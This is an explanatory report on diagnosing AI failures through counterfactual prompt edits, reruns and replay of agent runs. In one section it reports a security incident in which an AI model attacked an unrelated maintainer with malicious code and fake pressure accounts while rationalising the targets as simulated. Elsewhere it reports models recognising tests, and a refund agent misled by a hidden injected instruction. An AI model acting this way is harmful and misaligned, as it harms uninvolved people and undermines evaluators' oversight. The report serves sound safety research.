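Thirty runs of each version are enough to detect only large effects. When the error rates are near 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them extends about 25 points on either side of the estimate, and narrowing that to 10 points takes about 190 runs of each version. An edit that barely changes the error rate in 30 runs may therefore still have a modest effect.

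These figures also come from a single problem, but the diagnosis was about mixed-unit problems in general. To test the general claim, the tester should repeat the comparison on a sample of held-out mixed-unit problems. Running many problems a few times each is usually better than running a few problems many times, because the effect may differ a lot between problems.

### How an edit can mislead

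It is hard to change only one thing in a prompt. If a prompt contains the lengths "120 cm" and "1.5 m", changing "120 cm" to "1.2 m" removes the mixed units but also adds a decimal point. The tester can make a second edit that changes "1.5 m" to "150 cm" instead. If both edits make the errors rarer, the added decimal point is not the explanation. Accidental changes are a particular risk in long prompts. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model check edits for changes to more than one factor, and they discarded about a tenth of the edits.

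Edits can also mislead when a failure has two causes. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short function, randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds its second input. With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The table shows Gemma's error rates after changes to the two names, alongside those of an invented model that fails whenever a problem is long or mixes units.

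| Version | Gemma ("max" and "min") | Invented model (length and mixed units) |
|---|---|---|
| Both features present | 87% | 80% |
| Only the first removed | 17% | 80% |
| Only the second removed | 7% | 80% |
| Both removed | 3% | 10% |

For Gemma, the two names cause most of the errors only when they appear together. Replacing just "max" lowers the error rate by 70 points, and replacing just "min" lowers it by 80, so a tester who tried only one replacement might call that name the cause. The two reductions add up to far more than the original error rate, which shows that the effects overlap.

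In the invented model, by contrast, length and mixed units are each enough to cause failure, so removing only one has no effect. A tester who removed them one at a time would wrongly reject both. If the error rate stays the same after mixed units are removed, the errors in these problems don't depend on them, but mixed units might still be enough to cause errors in other problems. To find out, the tester can add mixed units to short problems that the model normally solves.

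An edit may also produce an input of a kind the model rarely receives. If every length has to be in metres, a sheet of paper becomes 0.0001 m thick, and the model may make a mistake because the number is unusual. It is safer to replace one ordinary wording with another, and to read some of the responses for signs that the model reacted to something strange in the input.

Trying many edits, like searching many categories, can produce chance findings. If a behaviour occurs in half of all runs, and the tester tries 15 edits that do nothing, with 30 runs of each, there is about a 28% chance that at least one edit will appear to cut the rate to 30% or less. The edit that appears to work best therefore needs fresh runs, preferably on other problems.

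### How CHIVE searches for causes

The Gemma example comes from CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. Karvonen and colleagues developed this system in Anthropic's Fellows programme and published it in August 2026. It looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary use and then investigates the cause, in four steps:

1. **Sampling.** The target model answers each prompt 30 times. For their main tests, the researchers used 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
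2. **Screening.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads all the responses to a prompt and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It then writes a yes/no question that defines the behaviour, and this question stays the same from then on.
3. **Investigation.** An agent built on the same model runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt and collects a new batch of responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the yes/no question for each response. The agent tests rival explanations as well as its own.
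4. **Verification.** A judge reads the record of the experiments and scores how well they support the explanation. It considers whether the question fairly captures the behaviour, whether each edit matches its description and whether the experiments isolate the cause.

A full investigation cost about $1.90, not counting the cost of running the target model. Screening took the most manual work because the first versions kept flagging dull or repetitive behaviour. The verification step is weaker than it sounds because the judge was another run of Opus 4.6 and could make the same mistakes as the investigator.

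The agent considered several other explanations for Gemma's error. Gemma made the mistake about as often (93% of the time) when the function stood alone, so the surrounding code wasn't responsible. Adding a comment that explained what the two inputs did lowered the rate only to 73%. With names that only suggested limits, "upper" and "lower", Gemma made the mistake 57% of the time.

CHIVE can also contradict the reasons a model gives. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and in its written reasoning it described the show as having been a big hit. But *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Someone reading the transcript would have had little reason to suspect the order of the list.

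### Why the written explanations are not the ground truth

Each investigation ends with a written explanation. Karvonen and colleagues describe these explanations as often compelling but don't treat them as the truth, because a language model wrote them and many are probably partly wrong or leave out important causes. According to the report on Gemma, for example, the error occurs because an expectation overrides the model's own mathematical steps. The experiments show that the names matter, but they didn't test whether anything inside Gemma overrides anything else. Karvonen and colleagues limit their explanations to claims about behaviour that edits can test, and make none about the internal computation.

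They therefore base their evaluations only on the measured results of the edits. From each investigation, they take up to four claims that a specific edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they drop the claims in between. The false claims are plausible because they come from edits that the agent thought worth trying. The false labels are somewhat less certain than the true ones, since a real change of 30 points will occasionally measure as 15 or less with batches of this size.

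The researchers then removed claims with vague causes and edits that changed several things. They also gave another agent a description of each edit and had it repeat the experiment, and about 90% of the claims survived. This check is useful because an effect that depends on an edit's exact wording is weak evidence about the feature the edit was meant to change. For Gemma, 1,294 of the 4,433 claims remained. The filters favour behaviour with a single clear cause, so CHIVE's results may not apply to failures with several or unclear causes.

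### Predicting the results from activations

A diagnosis that names the real cause should help a reader predict what will happen when the input changes. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* used this idea to test models' explanations of their own answers. If a model's explanation is that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader would expect the model to answer that penguins can fly too. The explanations often led to wrong predictions, and more plausible explanations were no more accurate.

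Karvonen and colleagues applied the same idea to tools that read a model's activations. An agent saw a transcript and one claim about an edit, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could also make up to five calls to one of these tools:

- **An activation oracle** is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The agent chose a part of the transcript and asked a question about it.
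- **A natural-language autoencoder** is trained to describe an activation in words. The agent chose up to 32 positions in the text and received a description of the activation at each.
- **A sparse autoencoder** splits an activation into features, like those that Delphi explains. For each position the agent chose, it received the 15 most active features with a short label for each.

The agents could not edit the prompt or the activations, because that would have let them run something close to the experiment they were meant to predict. The table gives the results for Gemma. The score is the probability that an agent rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

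| Evidence available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's score, and two of them lowered Gemini's score considerably. The result was the same for a second target model, for a target model that wrote out its reasoning, and for all 4,433 claims without the filters. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 optimise each tool's prompts and settings overnight, but this did not help.

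The tools did influence the agents' answers. The natural-language autoencoder changed Opus's answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to "this edit will have no effect". Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on the false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

One of the losses shows how the autoencoder can make a wrong cause seem more plausible. A user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. When the researchers changed that default, the behaviour disappeared. But the autoencoder's descriptions kept mentioning famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent decided that the default didn't matter. Without the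 autoencoder, the agent had leaned towards the right answer.

### Why the tools did not help

The tools almost never stated a causal link, and the weaker clues they gave were mostly visible in the transcript already. The natural-language autoencoder produced at least one clue supporting the claimed cause for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding this information to the transcript-only predictions improved the score by just 0.001.

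The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that they helped because narrow training leaves unusual content in the activations that appears nowhere in the prompt, such as a secret word the model has learned to hide. An agent can find it by looking for whatever seems out of place. But the cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary feature of the prompt, so it doesn't stand out.

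The researchers don't know whether activations lack the causal information or these tools fail to extract it. They also don't know how well any tool could have done, because some results may be impossible to predict without rerunning the model on the edited input.

Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases where the natural-language autoencoder had led researchers to the cause of an odd behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, without the tool's output, and asked for five possible causes. In at least 60% of attempts, the published cause was among the first three guesses. Four cases are a small sample, but they suggest that models can easily find plausible causes without the tool, and that a diagnosing model's main difficulty is choosing between them.

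### What this means for system cards

CHIVE tests only questions that anyone with access to the model could answer by editing the input and rerunning it. In their blog post, Karvonen and colleagues call it a proxy for Anthropic's use of these tools in its system cards, where such a check is usually unavailable. Most of the behaviours tested were fairly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. More sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may be represented more clearly in the activations.

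In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the post, one of the researchers says that the result lowered their opinion of the tools but did not test the strongest case for them. That case is behaviour that is hard to study by editing the input. For instance, a model might refrain from harming someone only because it has recognised a safety test. The obvious experiment is to make the test more realistic and see whether the model then causes harm, but it is very hard to write a realistic scenario in which a model could kill someone.

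Karvonen and colleagues recommend backing up causal claims in system cards with experiments that change the prompt or the activations, though they admit that a clean experiment is often hard to design. They also suggest stating which conclusions a reader could have drawn from the transcript alone and which came only from an interpretability tool. Most system cards don't make this comparison, so readers can't tell how much the tool added. An activation recorded after a deception may also represent the past deception and be weak evidence of what the model intended beforehand.

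### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's results as training data. They trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to each read its own transcripts and predict whether a particular edit would change its behaviour. Both models improved substantially on investigations they had not seen in training, and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts.

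The skill carried over to a different kind of test, in which the researchers added a hint to a question and asked the model whether removing it would change its answer. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change almost every time. After training, when the hint was the user's opinion about a personal dispute, it predicted a change in 82% of cases where removing the hint did change its answer and 9% of cases where it didn't. It still raised many false alarms on multiple-choice questions with hints such as a professor's opinion, where the figures were 83% and 53%.

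When Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true. The models seem to have learned general patterns in the target's behaviour, which an outside model can learn equally well, so the results don't show that the models can observe their own workings. Another group found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models in a narrower test, and Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the two findings differ.

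Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The larger model's accuracy at recognising when a hint had influenced it rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model did not improve. When other models used the explanations to predict the results of edits, weaker models did better and stronger ones were misled, because the explanations were confident and specific about effects but often wrong. Mayne, Kang and colleagues, however, found that models' explanations of their own decisions consistently helped others predict their behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues think the difference may be due to the tasks, since Mayne and colleagues studied classification decisions based on tables of data.

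### Reruns after a security incident

The UK's AI Security Institute used edits and reruns to investigate a real incident, described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026). Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 when it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted. In its reasoning, the model had described the people it targeted as simulated characters, so the obvious diagnosis was that it attacked because it mistook real people for part of the exercise.

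In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this diagnosis by restarting the run just before the attack. On long tasks, an agent continues from a written summary of its earlier work. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information into this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue, while another program simulated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

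If the mistake had caused the attack, correcting it should have made attacks rarer. After about four corrections, the model began to say more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 it attacked in every run. Attacks fell to 3 of 25 runs only when the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack.

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", favouring conclusions that allowed it to continue with the task. Its justifications support this. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often cited facts that proved nothing, such as a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also use. All of the clearly invalid justifications the researchers found were for the view that the maintainer was simulated.

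The reruns are good evidence against the simple version of the original diagnosis, but they leave some doubt about what the model believed while it was working. Its reasoning sometimes addressed contradictions in the edited summary, so it may have discounted the new information during the task but accepted it when asked directly. The gap between the models' answers and actions also depended on the question. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people, but only three showed a clear gap when asked just whether the maintainer was real. The researchers suspect that the underlying cause is training that rewards finishing tasks, but describe their evidence as indirect.

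The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of these reruns because it was too aware of being in a simulation. In a related set of 100 simulated scenarios, it stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. A model that has noticed the simulation may behave differently than it would in a real situation, so its reruns would be poor evidence of its real behavior.

In the same 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. The researchers could not determine the cause of the drop. Mythos 5.1 may be better aligned, or it may have behaved differently because it recognised the test. Anthropic's newer models recognised much more often that they were in a test of alignment, a possibility that Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need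 scenarios that the newer models don't recognise as tests.

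## Finding the step that made an agent fail by replaying the run

Järviniemi and colleagues knew where to intervene when they restarted Mythos 5's run, because the attack was easy to see in the transcript. In most failed runs, the mistake is harder to locate. An agent may take dozens of steps, calling tools and reading the results, and a mistake at step 6 may have no visible consequence until step 40. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that, unlike a traditional program, which throws an error at the point of failure, an agent can fail silently and continue to a wrong result.

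The step that does the damage may not be the one to fix. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to grant the refund, issues it, and sends the customer a polite message. The money leaves when the agent issues the refund, but that step only carries out the decision before it.

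Even a large number of transcripts shows only what accompanied the failures, not what caused them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, examined a public collection of attacks on agents. The malicious text arrived in a response from an online service in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but 84.6% of the tasks delivered the attack that way. The first figure may therefore reflect only how the designers built the benchmark, rather than any special danger in such responses.

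### What makes a step decisive

The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would turn the failure into a success. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to test a step by keeping everything before it the same, replacing its action with a correct one, and letting the agent continue to see whether it succeeds. In the refund example, the decisive step is the decision to refund, since there was nothing wrong with looking up the order.

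The correction should repair the suspected mistake and add nothing else, because a strong enough correction can make a run succeed from almost any step. For example, a note at step 1 containing the full solution would make step 1 count as decisive in nearly every failure. As with edits to a prompt, one rerun is weak evidence, because a correction only changes the probability of success.

### How well models find the step by reading

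The benchmark Who&When (2025) tested whether language models could find the decisive step from a transcript alone. It contained 184 failed runs by teams of agents, and people had labelled the agent and the step at fault. The best methods of the time named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

Current models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on part of Who&When. The models found the labelled step in 43–52% of the shorter runs (nine steps on average) and 25–39% of the longer ones (29 steps on average). The percentages imply test sets of only 63 and 28 runs, so the ranking of the models means little.

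The labels in Who&When come from people who read the transcripts, so they could be wrong too. *Who&When Pro* (2026) uses planted faults. Its pipeline exactly replays the first part of a successful run, injects one error and lets the agent continue, so the origin of the failure is known. This produced 12,326 labelled failures from 26 benchmarks. Jin and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna on the text portion and on the original Who&When. The table gives the best result among the three models and the result for ReCast. ReCast is a small network that Jin and colleagues trained on labelled failures to identify the step from Qwen's activations.

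| Method | Who&When, shorter runs | Who&When, longer runs | Who&When Pro, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | 16% | 6% | 26% |
| Best model, whole transcript at once | 27% | 18% | 33% |
| Best model, one step at a time | 32% | 21% | 64% |
| ReCast | 45% | 33% | 91% |

Models that read the whole transcript of a Who&When Pro failure did little better than chance at finding the step that caused it, and Qwen did worse. Checking one step at a time worked much better, probably because everything before the injected error comes from a successful run, so the first step that looks wrong is usually the right answer. Natural failures, by contrast, often contain earlier harmless mistakes.

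*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) gives a reason for caution about ReCast's 91%. Xu and Gao built a simple classifier that looked at the words of each step in isolation. In two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro, it found 95% and 100% of the injected errors from the agent's written reasoning. One of those errors was a claim that a book was ready to be put away, although an earlier step had noted that the book wasn't there. A person would notice this mistake by comparing the two steps. The classifier couldn't compare steps, so it must have recognised something in the wording of injected errors.

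In one of the systems, the agent's reasoning also stopped after the injected error. Xu and Gao fine-tuned models on these labels. The models scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao filled in reasoning for the later steps. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 scored 56–59%, and the two that were also tested with the reasoning filled in lost at most 9 points. Jin and colleagues trained ReCast on other failures from Who&When Pro before testing it on that benchmark, so some of its 91% may come from similar cues.

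A second benchmark in Xu and Gao's audit mixes injected and natural failures. A classifier that read one turn at a time found 66% of the injected errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of the injected errors and 55% of the natural ones. The injected and natural failures came from different kinds of tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a developer choosing a model to diagnose real failures should not rely on how models rank on injected ones.

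### Whether the model holds an answer it doesn't give

Zheng and colleagues asked whether models that name the wrong step still represent the right one internally. They trained probes on the activations of seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For the largest, Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe found the labelled step in 48% of the shorter runs, while the best of three prompting methods found it in 14%. They call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

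The comparison favours the probe, because only the probe was trained on labelled failures. It could have learned what failing steps tend to look like, as Xu and Gao's classifier did, even if the model had not identified the step at fault.

Zheng and colleagues also intervened on the models by taking a vote among attention heads that usually attended most to the labelled step and adding the result to the heads that influence the answer. Qwen's stated accuracy rose to 30%. This shows that the attention patterns contain useful information, but an accurate vote from any source would improve the answer if someone added it to those heads. The experiment also doesn't show whether the much larger models that developers use for diagnosis have a similar gap.

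### When experts choose different steps

Some failures may not have a single correct diagnosis. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently marked every step they considered responsible in 289 runs. They differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might think the agent should have searched the web first, while another considers it reasonable to start by writing code.

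MP-Bench, a benchmark by In and colleagues, keeps every expert's answer and ranks each step by the share of experts who marked it as a cause of the failure. When In and colleagues sampled several answers from each model, the answers covered the experts' different views well. They conclude that benchmarks that permit only one answer had understated the models' ability. The criticism is fair, and a ranked list is more useful to a developer than a single answer. But the experts did not replay the runs, so a step that all three marked could still be harmless.

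### What replay shows about the labels

Replay makes it possible to measure whether anything went wrong at a labelled step. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B that fixes bugs in real software projects. They took 47 failed runs, restored the state after various steps, and let the agent continue many times from each. This gives a curve along the run:

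V(t) = probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from the end of step t

V(0) is the agent's usual success rate on the task, and V is zero at the end of a failed run. In one run, the agent ran a search at step 6 that led it to the wrong part of the code. Of the 32 continuations started just before that step, 9 succeeded, compared with none of the 32 started just after it.

Four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, read the 47 transcripts and marked the first mistake in each. For 66% of the labels, the measured chance of success did not fall at the marked step. Only 7 of the models' 188 answers named the step with the largest fall. Some labels marked steps after the task was already lost, and others marked early slips that did not lower the chance of success. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra agreed on 52 of 57 transcripts, but about two thirds of each model's labels marked steps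 with no fall. Both also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator raised such false alarms much less often, but 5 of the 10 human labels that the researchers tested also marked steps with no fall.

The 66% is probably somewhat too high, because Shen and colleagues usually ran only 16 continuations on each side of a label. With so few, a real drop from 30% to 20% would be missed about a third of the time. Large drops would be hard to miss, though, and only 4 of the 95 distinct steps they tested showed a drop of 20 points or more.

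In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell over several steps and no single drop made up half of the loss, so naming one step is somewhat arbitrary. In simulations based on the measured curves, even a procedure that used 276 continuations per run found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. Shen and colleagues find it more reliable to report a point of no return, after which they can be confident that the chance of success stays below 15%.

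The curve also helps a developer decide when to abandon a run and start again. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting at the point the curve indicated would raise the success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the step a model labeled would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points. When they carried out 240 real restarts at points the curve indicated, 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing.

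This method can't find a mistake that makes the agent fail on every attempt, because V falls only when the agent does worse than it usually would. If the agent always misreads the same instruction, its chance of success is already near zero before it reaches that instruction. Shen and colleagues therefore chose failures only from the 21 of 150 tasks that the agent had solved in two to six of eight attempts. To find the cause of a consistent failure, the tester has to supply a correction.

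### Resampling a step

Shah's Causal Agent Replay looks for the responsible step by letting the agent make its decisions again:

1. Keep the recorded steps before step k.
2. Let the agent choose step k again, with nothing changed, and continue to the end. Repeat this many times.
3. Subtract the share of reruns that fail from 1, because the original run failed. The result is the effect of step k.
4. Repeat this for every step, and choose the latest one whose effect is clearly above zero.

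The last rule is necessary because resampling a step also resamples everything after it. Suppose that the support agent wrongly decides to refund in 40% of attempts and always carries out its decision. Restarting at either the order lookup or the decision lowers the failure rate from 100% to 40%, while restarting when the agent issues the refund leaves it at 100%. The lookup appears as important as the decision only because the agent decides again after it. The rule correctly picks the decision because it is the latest step with an effect.

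The rule's result depends on the number of reruns. If the agent cancels 5% of refunds when it is about to issue them, a tester with enough reruns will detect that small effect and wrongly move the blame to the later step. Requiring a minimum effect size as well would be safer.

Some failures happen only when the agent makes two mistakes. Suppose it issues a wrong refund only if it misreads the order and also skips a check, and that it makes each mistake 30% of the time, independently. If both steps stay as they were, the run always fails. If the agent redoes one of them, the run fails 30% of the time, and if it redoes both, 9% of the time. Redoing either step alone therefore lowers the failure rate by 70 percentage points. These two effects add up to 140 points, but redoing both steps lowers the rate by only 91.

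The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, avoids this double counting. It starts with both steps resampled, puts the recorded steps back one at a time, and averages each step's contribution over the possible orders. For each of the two mistakes, this is

½[(0.30 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.30)] = 0.455

The two values add up to 0.91, the total effect. Shah tested the method on a synthetic example with the same probabilities and a third, irrelevant step, and got estimates of 0.44, 0.45 and about 0.

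Shah validated both methods only on synthetic models with a few steps. In a real run, it can also be hard to hold a later step fixed while resampling an earlier one. For example, if the agent refuses the refund in the resampled step, the recorded confirmation no longer makes sense.

### Why one successful replacement proves little

Other methods replace a step with a correction. *DoVer* (2025) treats the diagnosing model's answer as a hypothesis, changes a plan or message at a saved point in the run, and resumes from there. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests corrections to every step. A language model reads each step, its context and feedback on the failure, and writes K small corrections. The system applies each correction separately and reruns the later steps. The step's responsibility score is 1 if at least one of the K reruns succeeds, and 0 otherwise.

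Bonagiri and colleagues used three corrections per step and report repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%. But they reran the steps only on a programming benchmark, where they could execute the code. On the other three benchmarks, which covered maths, web questions and medical browsing, they used a predicted outcome instead of a rerun.

The score also has no allowance for luck. If a rerun with no correction succeeds with probability p, then K useless corrections produce at least one success with probability

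1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Suppose the real mistake comes at step 11 and the agent makes it in 70% of attempts. A rerun from any of the first ten steps then has a 30% chance of avoiding the mistake, whatever the correction. With three corrections per step, the chance that at least one rerun avoids it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, so on average six or seven of those ten harmless steps would get a responsibility score of 1. With five corrections, the chance rises to about 83%.

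Results from the programming benchmark suggest that this problem occurs in practice. CausalFlow repaired 41.2% of failures there, while Self-Refine repaired 80.3% by having a model criticise and rewrite its own work, without looking for a responsible step. When a general rewrite fixes so many failures, a success after changing step 4 is weak evidence that step 4 was at fault.

The remedy is to rerun the agent from the same step just as many times without the edit and compare the success rates. The agent's success rate on the whole task is a poor substitute because the chance of success changes during the run. A placebo is also useful, as it was for edits to a single prompt, because an extra message may make the agent more careful whatever its content. The table gives an invented example for a suspected mistake at step 12.

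| Rerun from step 12 | Successes | Difference from no change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 9 of 30 | | |
| Placebo message of equal length | 10 of 30 | 3 points | −20 to 27 |
| Correction of the suspected mistake | 24 of 30 | 50 points | 28 to 72 |

Under the "any success counts" rule, all three versions would point to step 12. Under the comparison of success rates, only the correction does, and its rate is also 47 points higher than the placebo's. Five reruns of each version would be too few. If the correction did nothing, a difference at least as large as four successes with it and one without it, in either direction, would still arise by chance about a fifth of the time.

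A wrong-step control tests whether it matters which step is corrected. The tester makes a similar correction at a step that nobody suspects and compares the results with unedited reruns from that step. If this correction helps as much as the one at the suspected step, the agent probably benefits from any advice, and the diagnosis has not found the right step.

*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of control. Its system picks a suspect step, inserts a correction specific to that diagnosis, and reruns the agent. If the agent then succeeds, the system uses that result to refine its diagnosis. On four benchmarks it located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same diagnosing model. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, however, the corrected runs used temperature 0, which makes a model's choices least random, while the placebo and wrong-step runs used 0.2,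 so temperature could explain some of the difference in results.

A comparison with the start of the run can also show whether there was a decisive step. *Before the Fall* (2026) compares the failure rate from an intermediate point with the rate from the beginning. Of 25 natural failures by small local agents, 13 had a point after which failure became more likely, 5 were lost from the start, and 7 gave unstable results. For a task lost from the start, the developer probably needs a more capable model or better instructions. If the task itself is faulty, as some that Hu and colleagues examined were, no correction to the agent will help.

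### Whether the replay restores the same situation

All of these comparisons require the agent to restart from the situation it was in. In November 2026, Pakhomov and Nijkamp proposed a reporting standard based on that requirement. Under this standard, anyone who claims that something in an agent's history made it fail should restore a working copy of the run at that point, change only what the explanation names, and let the same agent continue. They describe four ways to change the history, shown here with the refund example.

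| Change to the history | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the error | Replace the decision to refund with a refusal | Whether the error causes what follows |
| Attribute the same text to another source | Present the decision as coming from another agent | Whether it matters who made the error |
| Substitute neutral text of equal length | Replace the earlier conversation with an uneventful one | Whether length alone causes the failure |
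| Insert an error | Put the decision to refund into a run where the agent had refused | Whether the error is enough to cause the failure |

Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models explicitly corrected a false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the same words appeared to come from elsewhere rather than from their own reasoning.

Editing the history does not undo the agent's actions. If the agent has already paid the refund, a history in which it refused contradicts the customer's account balance, and the agent may react to the contradiction. The tester then has to restart from before the payment or restore the balance too. In another study that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, agents tried to fix a series of bugs. They fixed 58.9% when each attempt began with correctly repaired code, but 36.5% when it began with the code left by earlier attempts.

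The standard also requires a replay certificate, which is the measured rate at which restored runs agree with the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp show why in an experiment that restored 24 intermediate states of a test environment where tools fail at random. They replaced the agent with a fixed script so that any difference had to come from the restoration. The saved and restored states had identical checksums, and each restored process used the same random seed as the original. The continuation still differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

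The snapshots had left out the live run's position in its sequence of random numbers. The restored runs restarted the sequence, so different tool calls failed. When the researchers saved and restored that position as well, all 24 states matched the live run. Comparing restored copies with one another would not have exposed the fault, because five copies of each state always agreed. The check has to compare a restored copy with the live run, or with a run rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps.

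None of these differences affected the final score, because the script retried failed calls until they worked. Nobody has measured how much such a fault would affect a real agent's results, since a real agent might give up after a failed call. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have not yet applied their full standard to an agent. Even its weakest requirement would improve on current practice, since none of the replay methods they reviewed, including DoVer, REFLECT, Causal Agent Replay and Who&When Pro, reports a measured rate of agreement. Shen and colleagues come close. They compared every replayed step with the recording, and in all five runs they checked, continuations from the start of the task were consistent with the agent's usual success rate.

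### What replay costs, and what to do when it is inexact

Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 continuations per run, many of them dozens of steps long. Asking a model where to search first saved little work, because its labels were rarely right. Testing one suspected step takes fewer continuations. Thirty reruns each of the original, the placebo and the correction add up to 90, and a wrong-step control with its own baseline adds 60. Detecting smaller effects takes far more. To detect differences of 8 to 10 points, Pakhomov and Nijkamp plan to run 864 continuations for each version of the history, three from each of 288 states.

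A developer can keep costs down by starting with a few unedited reruns. If most succeed, the failure may be too rare to justify a full investigation. If many failures have received the same diagnosis, the developer should spread the reruns over a sample of those failures, as with edited prompts.

Exact replay is often impossible with a model that runs on another company's servers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one such model, none of four calls reproduced its original answer, while all 34 calls did on a server they controlled. A tester can still compare success rates if the edited and unedited runs start from the same restored state and use the same model version and settings. Alternating between edited and unedited runs keeps a change by the provider from affecting only one kind. The result applies to the restored state, so the tester should report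 any evidence that this state matches the original.

Without a snapshot, the tester can rebuild the state by repeating the recorded actions and checking each result. Shen and colleagues succeeded with 74% of the runs they tried and dropped the others, whose outputs changed between executions. Failures that involve timing or random behaviour are probably more common among the dropped runs, so a study of the remaining runs may miss them. For actions with real consequences, such as refunds and emails, the tools have to be simulated, and the agent may notice.

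If only the transcript remains, the diagnosing model can still list several candidate steps, with the correction to each that it predicts would have prevented the failure. A developer can then save the state of similar runs and try those corrections the next time one fails.

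## Using improvement on held-out data as a test

Developers usually want a diagnosis so that they can improve the target model, so a natural test is to act on it and see whether the model gets better. The argument is that a correct diagnosis should lead to a fix that raises the target model's score on examples it hasn't seen. If the score rises, the diagnosis was presumably correct. This conclusion depends on three premises:

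1. The fix follows from the diagnosis. If the developer also cleaned the data or changed the training settings, the gain may have come from that.
2. A wrong diagnosis would not have helped as much.
3. The examples are truly held out.

The second premise is the hardest to satisfy, because almost any further training may help. Suppose that training on the recommended problems raises the score 80% of the time if the diagnosis is right and 60% of the time if it is wrong. A rise then multiplies the odds that the diagnosis is right by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, which raises a 50% chance to 57%. Now suppose the developer requires the recommended training to beat an equal amount of other training by a set margin. If it does so 70% of the time when the diagnosis is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong, passing this test raises a 50% chance to 88%.

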